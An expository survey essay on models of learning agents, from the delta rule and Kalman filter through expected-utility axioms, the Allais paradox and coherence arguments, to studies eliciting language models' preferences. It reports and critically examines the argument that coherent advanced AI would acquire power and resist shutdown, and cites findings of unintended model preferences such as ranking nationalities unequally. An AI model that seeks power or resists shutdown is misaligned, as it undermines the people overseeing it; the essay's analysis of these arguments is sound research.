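# Empirical and formal methods for modelling learning agents, and the assumptions they carry

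## What a model of a learning agent is and where its assumptions enter

A model of a learning agent is a description, usually mathematical, of how a system turns experience into choices. Psychologists build such models of rats and people, economists of buyers and sellers, and computer scientists of the programs they train. Broadly, a researcher can either start from the problem the agent faces and work out what a good solution looks like, or collect a record of choices and search for a rule that reproduces it. Both approaches require the researcher to choose some assumptions. The conclusions people care about, such as that anxious patients learn abnormally, often depend more on one of those assumptions than on the mathematics or the data.

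### Agents, policies and models

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. This definition is deliberately broad, and covers a thermostat as well as a pigeon or a chess program. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the standard notation. The agent's history h is the list of everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each possible next action a after that history. Learning is how the policy depends on the history. Two rats with the same pair of levers have different histories if the levers gave them different rewards yesterday, and if the rats are learners, they will press differently today.

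The word "model" has two uses that are easily confused. A researcher has a model of the agent, and the agent may have its own model of the world. Levine defines the agent's model as a pair of probability rules, one for which observations come from which hidden states of the world and one for how actions change those states. These rules may not match how the world works. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. A researcher's model of an agent often includes a guess about the agent's model of the world, and either model can be wrong.

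Much of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, in which a subject repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards that may drift during the session. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) analyses several such datasets. In one, people press one of four keys and earn between 1 and 100 points. In another, rats choose between two nose ports whose reward probabilities drift independently. These tasks require little planning. The subject mainly has to estimate each option's value from noisy rewards and decide when to try an option that currently looks worse.

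A model of behaviour in such a task can be used normatively, to specify what an agent should do by some standard, such as earning the most points, or descriptively, to specify what the agent does. The same equation can serve both purposes. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, discusses two families of theory about how animals learn that one event predicts another, and claims that these theories both follow from principles of rational design and capture a wide range of experimental results. The two claims need separate evidence, because the rule an animal follows may not be optimal.

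### Marr's three levels

Two researchers can also disagree about an agent because they are answering different questions about it. The neuroscientist David Marr met this problem in the study of vision. Physiologists had found single brain cells that respond to particular patterns, even to hands, but this did not enable anyone to program a hand detector. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) concluded that the field lacked an analysis of the problem that vision solves, and proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels.

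His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the register does, which is addition, and why it adds rather than multiplies. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these constraints define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The register might, for example, use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the physical implementation, such as the register's transistors or a child with a pencil, both of which may run the same algorithm.

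The levels constrain one another only loosely, so some facts need an explanation at one level and not at another. Afterimages, such as the spot you see after staring at a light bulb, come mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. A satisfactory explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two apparent orientations, must also mention that the drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

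Models that theorists derive from a statement of the problem mostly belong to Marr's top level. They specify what a good solution computes but not how an agent computes it. Models that psychologists fit to choices usually make claims about the algorithm, such as which quantities the subject stores and how each new reward changes them. Behaviour can help test these claims because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when information is scarce. Marr and Tomaso Poggio dropped their first algorithm for stereo vision because of this kind of evidence, but left the computational theory behind it unchanged. Neural recordings bear most directly on the implementation.

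### Derivation and fitting

To derive a model, a researcher starts with a description of the environment and an objective, and sometimes adds limits on memory or computation. The researcher then derives a policy, a learning rule, or a theorem about every agent that meets these conditions. The method uses no data on behaviour, which makes it appealing because it can cover agents that nobody has observed or built. This is also its weakness, because the result describes a real agent only to the extent that the agent and its environment meet the conditions.

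To fit a model to recorded choices, the researcher writes down families of candidate rules with adjustable parameters, computes how probable each parameter setting makes the choices, and keeps the setting in each family that makes them most probable. A careful researcher then checks the fitted rules on held-out data, meaning choices not used in the fitting. The output is a set of parameter values for each subject and a ranking of the families. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the traditional practice as "theory-first", because the candidates came from existing theory. Newer methods let a computer search much larger families.

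Most work mixes the two, deriving the form of the rule and fitting its parameters to data. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, for instance, includes a learning rule that is optimal for rewards whose mean drifts, and treats the fitted parameters as the participant's beliefs about how fast the mean drifts and how noisy the rewards are. This step from a fitted number to a belief is easy to miss.

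### One learning rule, reached twice

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that a signal predicts food or shock. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) restates it. Let V be the strength of the association between a light and food, and λ the greatest strength that this amount of food can support. After each pairing, V changes by k(λ − V), where k is a constant fraction. The difference λ − V is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. Learning is fast at first and slows as the gap closes. When two signals appear together, the rule adds their strengths and uses the difference between λ and that sum to update both.

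Most of the rule's success in explaining experiments came from that last clause. In blocking, which Leon Kamin reported in 1968, an animal first learns that a light predicts food, then meets the light and a tone together, followed by the same food. It learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and leaves almost no error. More surprisingly, the rule also implies that a signal can lose strength even when food follows it every time. Rescorla describes a test of this by Lattal and Nakajima (1998), in which rats learned that a light and two sounds each signalled a food pellet. The experimenters then presented the light with one of the sounds, followed by a single pellet. If each signal has a strength of 1, the pair predicts 2, the error is −1, and both should weaken. The rats' response to that sound fell sharply, while they kept responding to the other one. Results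 like these led researchers to apply the rule widely. In 1996, Siegel and Allan's *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* listed applications in social psychology, human category learning and the regulation of the body.

For a bandit task the rule needs only new letters. Let Q be the estimated value of an option, r the reward it has just paid, and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1:

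Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This is the delta rule. Its history so far does not involve optimality, but one can also derive the rule, and the derivation puts a condition on α.

If the option's average reward never changes, the natural estimate is the mean of all the rewards so far, which can be updated without storing them. For example, if nine rewards average 5 and the tenth is 15, the new mean is 5 + 0.1 × (15 − 5) = 6. The nth reward moves the mean by 1/n of the prediction error, so the delta rule computes a running average exactly if α = 1/n, falling from 1 on the first trial to 0.1 on the tenth. Gershman gives a more general version for several signals at once. With a learning rate that shrinks in this way, the Rescorla-Wagner rule converges on the association strengths that make the observed rewards most probable.

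Now suppose that the average drifts. After every trial it takes a random step with variance v = 1, and each reward scatters around the current average with variance s = 2. Old rewards are evidence about an average that has since moved, so they should count for less. If the steps and the scatter both follow normal distributions, the best possible estimator is a procedure called the Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, lay out step by step. Beside the estimate Q it keeps a second number, w, the variance of its own uncertainty about the average. On each trial it applies the delta rule with

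α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

and then resets w to (1 − α)(w + v). Drift adds to the uncertainty and each new reward removes some. The two balance at w = 1: then α = 2/4 = 0.5, and the new w is 0.5 × 2, which is 1 again. An agent that starts out knowing nothing about the option would use these learning rates:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average never changes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
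| Average drifts (v = 1, s = 2) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

By trial ten, the first reward still carries a tenth of the weight in the estimate with a fixed average, as much as any other reward, but only about 0.15 per cent with a drifting average.

Only the ratio of drift to noise matters for the rate at which α settles. A little algebra gives v/s = α²/(1 − α), so a settled learning rate of 0.1 is right for a world where the noise variance is ninety times the drift variance, and 0.9 is right where drift is about eight times noise. One parameter thus encodes a belief about the world, if the agent is optimal. That condition is doing a lot. Suppose a researcher fits the delta rule to someone's choices and finds α = 0.5. The person may believe that the rewards drift, or may simply have a habit of splitting the difference between the old estimate and the new reward, whatever the task.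 The choices from one such task fit both stories equally well. (Whether people use the delta rule at all is a further empirical question.)

### Where the assumptions enter

Assumptions enter this example, and every other model of a learning agent, through the variables, the functional form, the objective and the environment.

The variables are the quantities that the agent is assumed to track. The original rule stores one number per signal. If an animal hears a tone many times with nothing following it, it later learns more slowly that the tone predicts food. A single number can't explain this effect, because the tone's number starts at zero and the error is also zero when nothing follows, so the number should not change. Gershman shows that the Kalman filter reproduces the effect, because uncertainty about the tone shrinks with each presentation and the learning rate shrinks with it. In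 a similar case, earlier models of monkeys choosing among pictures had mostly counted the appeal of a new picture as part of its estimated reward. Kasenberg and colleagues found that most of their better-fitting programs kept novelty and reward as separate quantities.

Functional form means the shape of the equations that connect the variables. Keeping the learning rate α constant is one choice of form, and *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* points out that a learner with a constant rate cannot switch between gradual learning and learning from a single event. Adding up the strengths of several signals is another choice, and so is the way estimates are turned into actions. The delta rule does not specify this last step, so a researcher who wants to fit choices has to add a rule for how often an agent picks an option it values at 6 over one it values at 5.

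Another component is the objective, the standard by which one policy or estimate counts as better than another. The running average is the right estimate for an agent that minimises its squared errors. An agent that minimises the absolute size of its errors would instead track the median, moving its estimate up or down by a fixed step however large the error was. Objectives also differ in what the agent estimates. Rescorla and Wagner's rule estimates the reward on the present trial, whereas many reinforcement-learning models estimate all the reward still to come. In a bandit task, the objective also governs exploration. Levine contrasts an agent that maximises expected utility, and so values information only for what it later helps to obtain, with an agent that values information directly. The two may choose differently even when they have the same beliefs.

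Assumptions about the environment moved α from 0.1 to 0.5 in the table. A derivation makes these assumptions explicit because the mathematics cannot start without them, but researchers tend to leave them unstated when fitting a model. If the subject is a good learner, a researcher who fits a constant learning rate is in effect claiming that the subject takes the world to be drifting at a steady pace, though the choice looks like one of functional form. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* fits both constant and declining rates to the same participants, so the choice can at least be tested against data.

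### Idealisations and untested assumptions

Every model contains false statements, and these are not always defects. Gershman's simulations use only an animal's expectation of reward to predict how strongly it responds. He calls this assumption "certainly false", since motivation and the particular stimulus also matter, but keeps it because it allows predictions across many experiments. This is an idealisation, a simplification that a modeller knows is false but adopts in the belief that the conclusion does not depend on it. An untested assumption is a premise that the conclusion does depend on and that nobody has checked against the agents in question.

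The economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions, writing "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption. The premise that rewards are equally noisy on every trial, for example, could be any of the three. It might mean that changes in the noise have a negligible effect on learning, a factual claim that can be tested. It might restrict the theory to tasks with steady noise. Or it might be a heuristic step that makes the mathematics easier to develop. The objection that noise does vary could refute the theory only on the first reading, and on the second it would narrow where the theory applies.

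A practical way to test an assumption is to change it and see whether the conclusion changes. Piray and Daw's discussion of learning rates includes one case where it does and one where it doesn't. In the second case, the standard models assume that average rewards drift smoothly, while many experiments use sudden reversals in which the good option becomes the bad one. When applied to tasks with reversals, the models still detect faster change and raise their learning rates, so smooth drift is a sound idealisation for the main prediction.

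The same models also assumed that the noise in individual rewards was fixed and known to the learner, and this assumption does change the conclusion. Drift and noise both make rewards harder to predict, but faster drift should raise the learning rate and greater noise should lower it. A model that allows only drift to vary will therefore treat extra noise as extra drift and raise its learning rate. Nassar and colleagues varied the noise in a prediction task and found that people's learning rates fell as noise rose. Piray and Daw's model estimates both quantities, which is possible because drift makes successive rewards resemble each other and noise makes them less alike. They argue that earlier studies, which reported abnormal responses to change in anxious people and other patient groups, may have mistaken a problem with judging noise for a problem with responding to change. Those studies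 could not distinguish the two because their experiments had not varied the noise.

An untested assumption can remain in a successful model for a long time. The joint error term in Rescorla and Wagner's model implies that two equally salient signals, presented together and followed by food, gain or lose the same amount of strength, however strong each was beforehand. Almost three decades after the model appeared, experiments in Rescorla's own laboratory suggested that they sometimes do not. He called the flaw potentially quite damaging, and in 2003 he left open whether it would prove fatal to models of this kind.

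## Deriving agents from axioms of consistent preference

Both derivations of the delta rule assumed that the agent's objective was to estimate the average reward with the smallest squared error. Economists and decision theorists can also derive the objective. They start from a few conditions on an agent's preferences, for example that it should not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and prove that any agent meeting the conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average of some number. The result holds however the agent is built and whatever its tastes. Since the late 2000s, some AI safety researchers have used it to predict the behaviour of machines not yet built, and other researchers have argued that it can't support such predictions.

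### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in the 1940s. Their agent chooses among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
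- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of Z is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p to one that gives Y with probability p, so long as both give the same thing the rest of the time.

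According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. As Levine notes, the preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, much as the same temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

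A sketch of the proof shows how each axiom is used. Suppose the best outcome on offer is a week in Rome, the worst is getting nothing, and dinner at a restaurant lies in between. Let Rome have utility 1 and getting nothing have utility 0. By completeness and continuity, there is some chance of Rome that the agent likes exactly as much as a guaranteed dinner. If that chance is 0.3, dinner has utility 0.3. Suppose the agent must now choose between a coin flip for dinner and a 0.2 chance of Rome. By independence, replacing the dinner in the coin flip with a 0.3 chance of Rome makes no difference to the agent. The coin flip is therefore as good as a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance of Rome, so by transitivity the agent chooses the 0.2 chance. The same procedure reduces any lottery to a single chance of Rome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

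The number 0.3 thus records where the agent switches from one option to the other. The theorem represents the agent's choices without describing the mechanism behind them, so it does not imply that the agent looked up 0.3 and then chose. A machine that multiplies stored utilities by probabilities can satisfy the axioms, and so can one that reads its choices from a very long table. In Marr's terms, the theorem belongs to the computational level and leaves the algorithm open. The theorem also makes "maximise your expected utility" odd advice, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and one that violates them has no such utility function to maximise.

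### Savage and small worlds

Real agents rarely know the exact odds of the outcomes they face. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Each act leads to one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. In Savage's theory, preferences among acts reveal beliefs as well as tastes. If the cook would rather win a prize on the egg being good than win the same prize on a fair coin landing heads, the cook treats the egg as more than 50 per cent likely to be good. Given enough such comparisons, Savage's axioms determine both a probability for every event and a utility for every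 outcome. According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the key difference between the two theorems is that von Neumann and Morgenstern take the agent's probabilities as given, while Savage constructs them from its preferences.

The method requires a complete list of the states the world might be in, and the outcome of every act in every state. Savage thought it ridiculous to suppose that anyone could plan a whole life this way, and added that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess would be impossible. He therefore restricted his theory to "small worlds", simplified decision problems in which someone has already decided which distinctions matter. The egg problem, for example, has two states and three acts, and ignores the possibility that a guest is allergic to eggs.

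This restriction is serious for a learning agent because Savage's agent can learn which of the listed states is the actual one, but cannot learn that the list is missing a state. The restriction matters little in a bandit task, which the experimenter deliberately designs as a small world. But a delivery drone flying over a city can encounter states missing from its list, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose that list.

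### What inconsistency costs

The traditional reason for accepting the axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one she prefers. She has a cup of tea and ten pence. A trader offers her cocoa in return for the tea and a penny, and she accepts. He then offers coffee for the cocoa and a penny, then tea for the coffee and a penny, and she accepts both. She now has the tea she started with and seven pence. After two more rounds she has tea and one penny. Philosophers call this a money pump.

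The money pump depends on several assumptions. The woman must judge each offer without considering what offers might follow. Her preferences must stay the same as her money runs out. A trader must know those preferences and have all three drinks. Finally, and importantly, the tea at the end must count as the same outcome as the tea at the beginning.

Philosophers have since designed money pumps that are meant to work even on agents who know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book offers an argument for each of the four axioms, of which the argument for continuity is the weakest. Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of death to gain a dollar violates continuity. They will pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may look foolish, but it never involves a certain loss.

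### The Allais paradox

People also violate independence, and go on doing so after careful thought. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the usual version, a person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and each option pays as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
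| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Given a choice between A and B, many people take A, because B carries a 1 per cent risk of missing out on a fortune. Given a choice between C and D, many of the same people take D, because a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and five million is a lot more than one. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring A to B means

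u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), and hence 0.11 u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5).

Preferring D to C means

0.90 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and hence 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

These contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices, however averse to risk the person is. The table shows why. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Independence requires that column to make no difference, and without it the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

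Savage picked A and D when he first met the problem. He then laid it out by ticket, switched from D to C, and concluded that he had corrected an error. Because he held the axioms to be normative, his lapse was not evidence against them, though it does count against them as a description of how people choose. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), put a version with smaller sums to 72 people. Eighty-two per cent preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When they removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, 83 per cent preferred the remaining 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to the remaining 34 per cent chance of 2,400. In much of the later work on risky choice, researchers try to predict such departures from the axioms, most recently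 with neural networks fitted to human choices in thousands of gambles.

Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows they gave up a certain million. If that outcome is worse than simply getting nothing, choosing A and D does not violate the axiom. But theorists can excuse any violation by splitting an outcome in two this way, and each split makes the axiom exclude less behaviour.

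### The coherence argument

The prediction about AI comes from what its proponents call coherence arguments. Thornley traces the central claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that nobody can represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
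2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

Many who make this argument add that such agents will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and will therefore tend to acquire power and resist shutdown.

The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the machine will work. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known statement of it, opens with the question of why an AI would care which formalism is popular among academics. Supporters of the argument answer that an agent that departs from expected utility does worse by its own standards, whatever those are.

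Thornley disputes premise 1. He checked the theorems cited for it and found that none of them states it. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining support for the premise comes from money-pump arguments, which need extra assumptions.

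Completeness is the axiom where those assumptions look most doubtful. An agent that has to choose between two options may still violate it, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways and completeness allows only indifference. A person offered either of two pots, each containing ten dollars, is indifferent, and adding a dollar to one pot makes them prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may be unable to rank these, even after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg alone and the egg with a dollar would both need the same number as the album, yet the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

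The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent. It starts with the egg and a dollar, which it can keep or swap for the album. If it swaps, it can then keep the album or swap it for the egg without the dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar. Thornley's answer is a simple policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option already turned down. An agent that follows this policy will keep the album once it has given up the egg and the dollar.

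He also shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last of them. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if something available there is no worse than what it is giving up, so it always has an acceptable option left. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen (2023) with a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences in this way. The objection also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume complete preferences.

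Some critics reply that the policy is a patch, and that an agent using it ends up behaving coherently anyway, just less directly. This is partly right. Once the agent has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as though it had ranked the album at least as high, and an observer of that single episode could easily fit a utility function to it. The difference between this agent and a utility maximiser would appear only over many episodes, for example if the agent sometimes kept the egg and sometimes swapped it, and the extra dollar made no difference to how often.

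Another critic, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, complained that by Thornley's standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since people can doubt their assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from earlier authors, and by that definition he is right. The critic is still right that a theorem together with some plausible assumptions can be good grounds for a prediction, but then the assumptions need evidence of their own.

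Premise 1 can fail even if the agent ranks every outcome. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, an essay written in response to Thornley's, describes a game with a hidden whole number. The player may name a number or refuse to play, and nothing happens if they refuse. The player loses by naming the hidden number and wins by naming any other. Refusing is not dominated, because every number loses in one possible case. Yet refusing doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities the player assigns to the numbers. Suppose the loss is a million times as bad as the win is good. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number has a probability far below one in a million, and naming it has higher expected utility than refusing. The same reasoning works for any other ratio.

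Commenters objected that a player who turns down every bet that could lose is clearly forgoing gains, so "dominated" is too weak a test. The example also relies on an infinite list of possibilities, and the essay leaves open whether the claim holds for games of bounded length. The example refutes the general theorem but is weak evidence about real machines.

### Whether pressure removes incoherence

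Premise 2 is a forecast that depends on what happens to inconsistent agents. Levine gives two reasons for it. First, an agent with cyclic preferences ends up poorer, so competition may gradually favour agents that look like maximisers. Second, reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, which encodes an objective explicitly.

Competition is the less convincing of these. Company boards operate in fierce markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Such boards survive, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit the cycles, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. An agent with cyclic preferences may also see no reason to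 change them. Each swap gave the tea drinker something she liked better than what she had, and was worth the penny to her. Consistency also takes computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better by not attempting it.

Training is a stronger mechanism because it works without a hostile trader. An agent that goes round in circles on a task with a deadline scores badly, and the training algorithm adjusts it whether or not the agent notices a problem. But this pressure acts only on inconsistencies that lower reward. An agent can leave two outcomes unranked if it never has to choose between them in training, and it can have different preferences in different kinds of task if developers score the tasks separately. The mechanism therefore supports a narrower prediction, that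 agents become consistent about the things their training scores.

### Utilities over whole histories

Even if sufficiently advanced agents do maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that they pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems don't support this step, because every agent maximises some utility function if outcomes can be whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the point by noting that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. The tea drinker is a perfect maximiser if the sequence "tea, cocoa, coffee, tea, three pence gone" has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. A robot that only twitches can be made a maximiser in the same way. This takes the earlier defence of the Allais choices to its limit. Because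 the theorems exclude no behaviour when outcomes are defined this way, they can't on their own predict that a machine will seek power.

Shah's critics mostly accept the mathematics, but reply that the argument was always about agents that care about outcomes, not agents that prefer particular sequences of trades. An agent that wants tea and money loses by going round the cycle. This reply is fair, but it needs the further assumption that advanced AI systems will care mainly about outcomes. The best support for that assumption again comes from training. Developers who reward a system for working code or a completed purchase give it no credit for going in circles, so a preference for circular histories would be unlikely to survive training.

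Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest conclusion that coherence arguments point to a pressure towards goals, not a logical necessity. Shah does not deny that people will probably build goal-directed agents. The strength of the pressure remains in dispute, and the axioms contain no information about it.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists incomplete preferences and the triviality of utilities over histories among the known problems with this framework. It adds that the theory usually places the agent outside its environment and treats its decisions as having no outside cause. A real agent is part of its environment, which can influence the agent's decisions as well as their results.

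### Preference tests on language models

Some of this dispute has become testable, because researchers can put thousands of choices to a language model. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, relies mainly on stated preferences, which the researchers collect by describing two outcomes and asking the model which it prefers. They then fit a utility to each outcome, using an approach named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the probability of choosing one outcome over another rises with the difference between their utilities. An occasional inconsistent answer therefore counts as noise. The choices formed coherent rankings, which differed from model to model. Researchers have found some preferences in this way that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

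A study of this design can show that a single ranking accounts for a model's answers, but not that the model's preferences are complete, because a forced choice doesn't allow the answer "I can't compare these". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same objection to the human judgements that developers use to align AI systems. People giving these judgements are generally required to pick one of the alternatives, so the questionnaire itself imposes completeness. Thornley's example suggests a better test, in which a researcher finds two outcomes that a model picks equally often, adds a small bonus to one, and sees whether the model's choices shift.

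Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested more of the conditions that economists place on preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation, by answering with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next word or fragment a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The odds of answering A rather than B are exp((s(A) − s(B))/τ), where s is the score and the "temperature" τ sets how random the choice is. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model people whose utilities contain random noise. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in the seven models whose inner workings are public. For the other five, they mostly sampled answers repeatedly.

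The results suggest that each model has a fairly stable ordering of portfolios. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third in 85.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio the value μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Their estimates of β ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. At the lowest β, a risky portfolio with μ = 10 and σ = 30 has a value of about 6.9, and a safe one with μ = 5 and σ = 10 has a value of 4.6. At the highest β, the values are about −1.4 and 3.6. Investors could therefore end up with different portfolios depending on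 which model they delegated the choice to.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. A consistent chooser offered the same portfolio under both letters would pick each letter half the time. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means equal odds and 0 means always picking the same letter. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, also changed the odds between the original two, in some models drastically. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by averaging over both orders of each pair before testing for cycles. The transitive preferences are therefore averages over two prompts, and the order of the options may still decide a close choice in any single prompt.

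Some of the tests in this study are also weaker than their names suggest. The "completeness" test checks only that the model answers with one of the letters offered, which an agent with many preferential gaps could do. The test with the added portfolio differs from the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so a model could pass every test and still make the Allais choices. The results also describe only models that had no opportunity to deliberate, because each answer was a single letter.

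Buchanan and Foster checked their method by training a small model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, and then estimating β from its choices on new portfolios. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The procedure can therefore find a preference of the assumed form when a model has one, and developers can deliberately train a model to have such a preference.

All of these tests compare choices with other choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's ranking influences anything else it does. They first repeated the elicitation with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination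 of model and kind of outcome. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese as competition entries. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts against each other without knowing which version each came from.

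If the ranking worked as an incentive, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, they won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Neither a wider gap between the two utilities nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a difference.

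A null result like this could simply mean that the models can't vary the quality of their work, or that the judges can't tell. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both explanations by changing the prompt in other ways:

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
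| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Texts the models wrote for preferred outcomes did no better than ordinary texts, winning 48.6 per cent of the time. Texts they wrote when urged to do well had easily beaten those ordinary texts, so the models were not already doing their best.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer motives from an elicited ranking. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities, believed the offer and was indifferent to effort would have worked harder to save a thousand people it ranked highly. But the experiment tests all three conditions together, and a model that thought the sponsor was fictional would produce the same result. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models did not ignore the promised consequence altogether, but training against harmful requests could explain that without any belief in the sponsor.

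Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and preferences may guide behaviour that is closer to the original question. They cite work from earlier in 2026 by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

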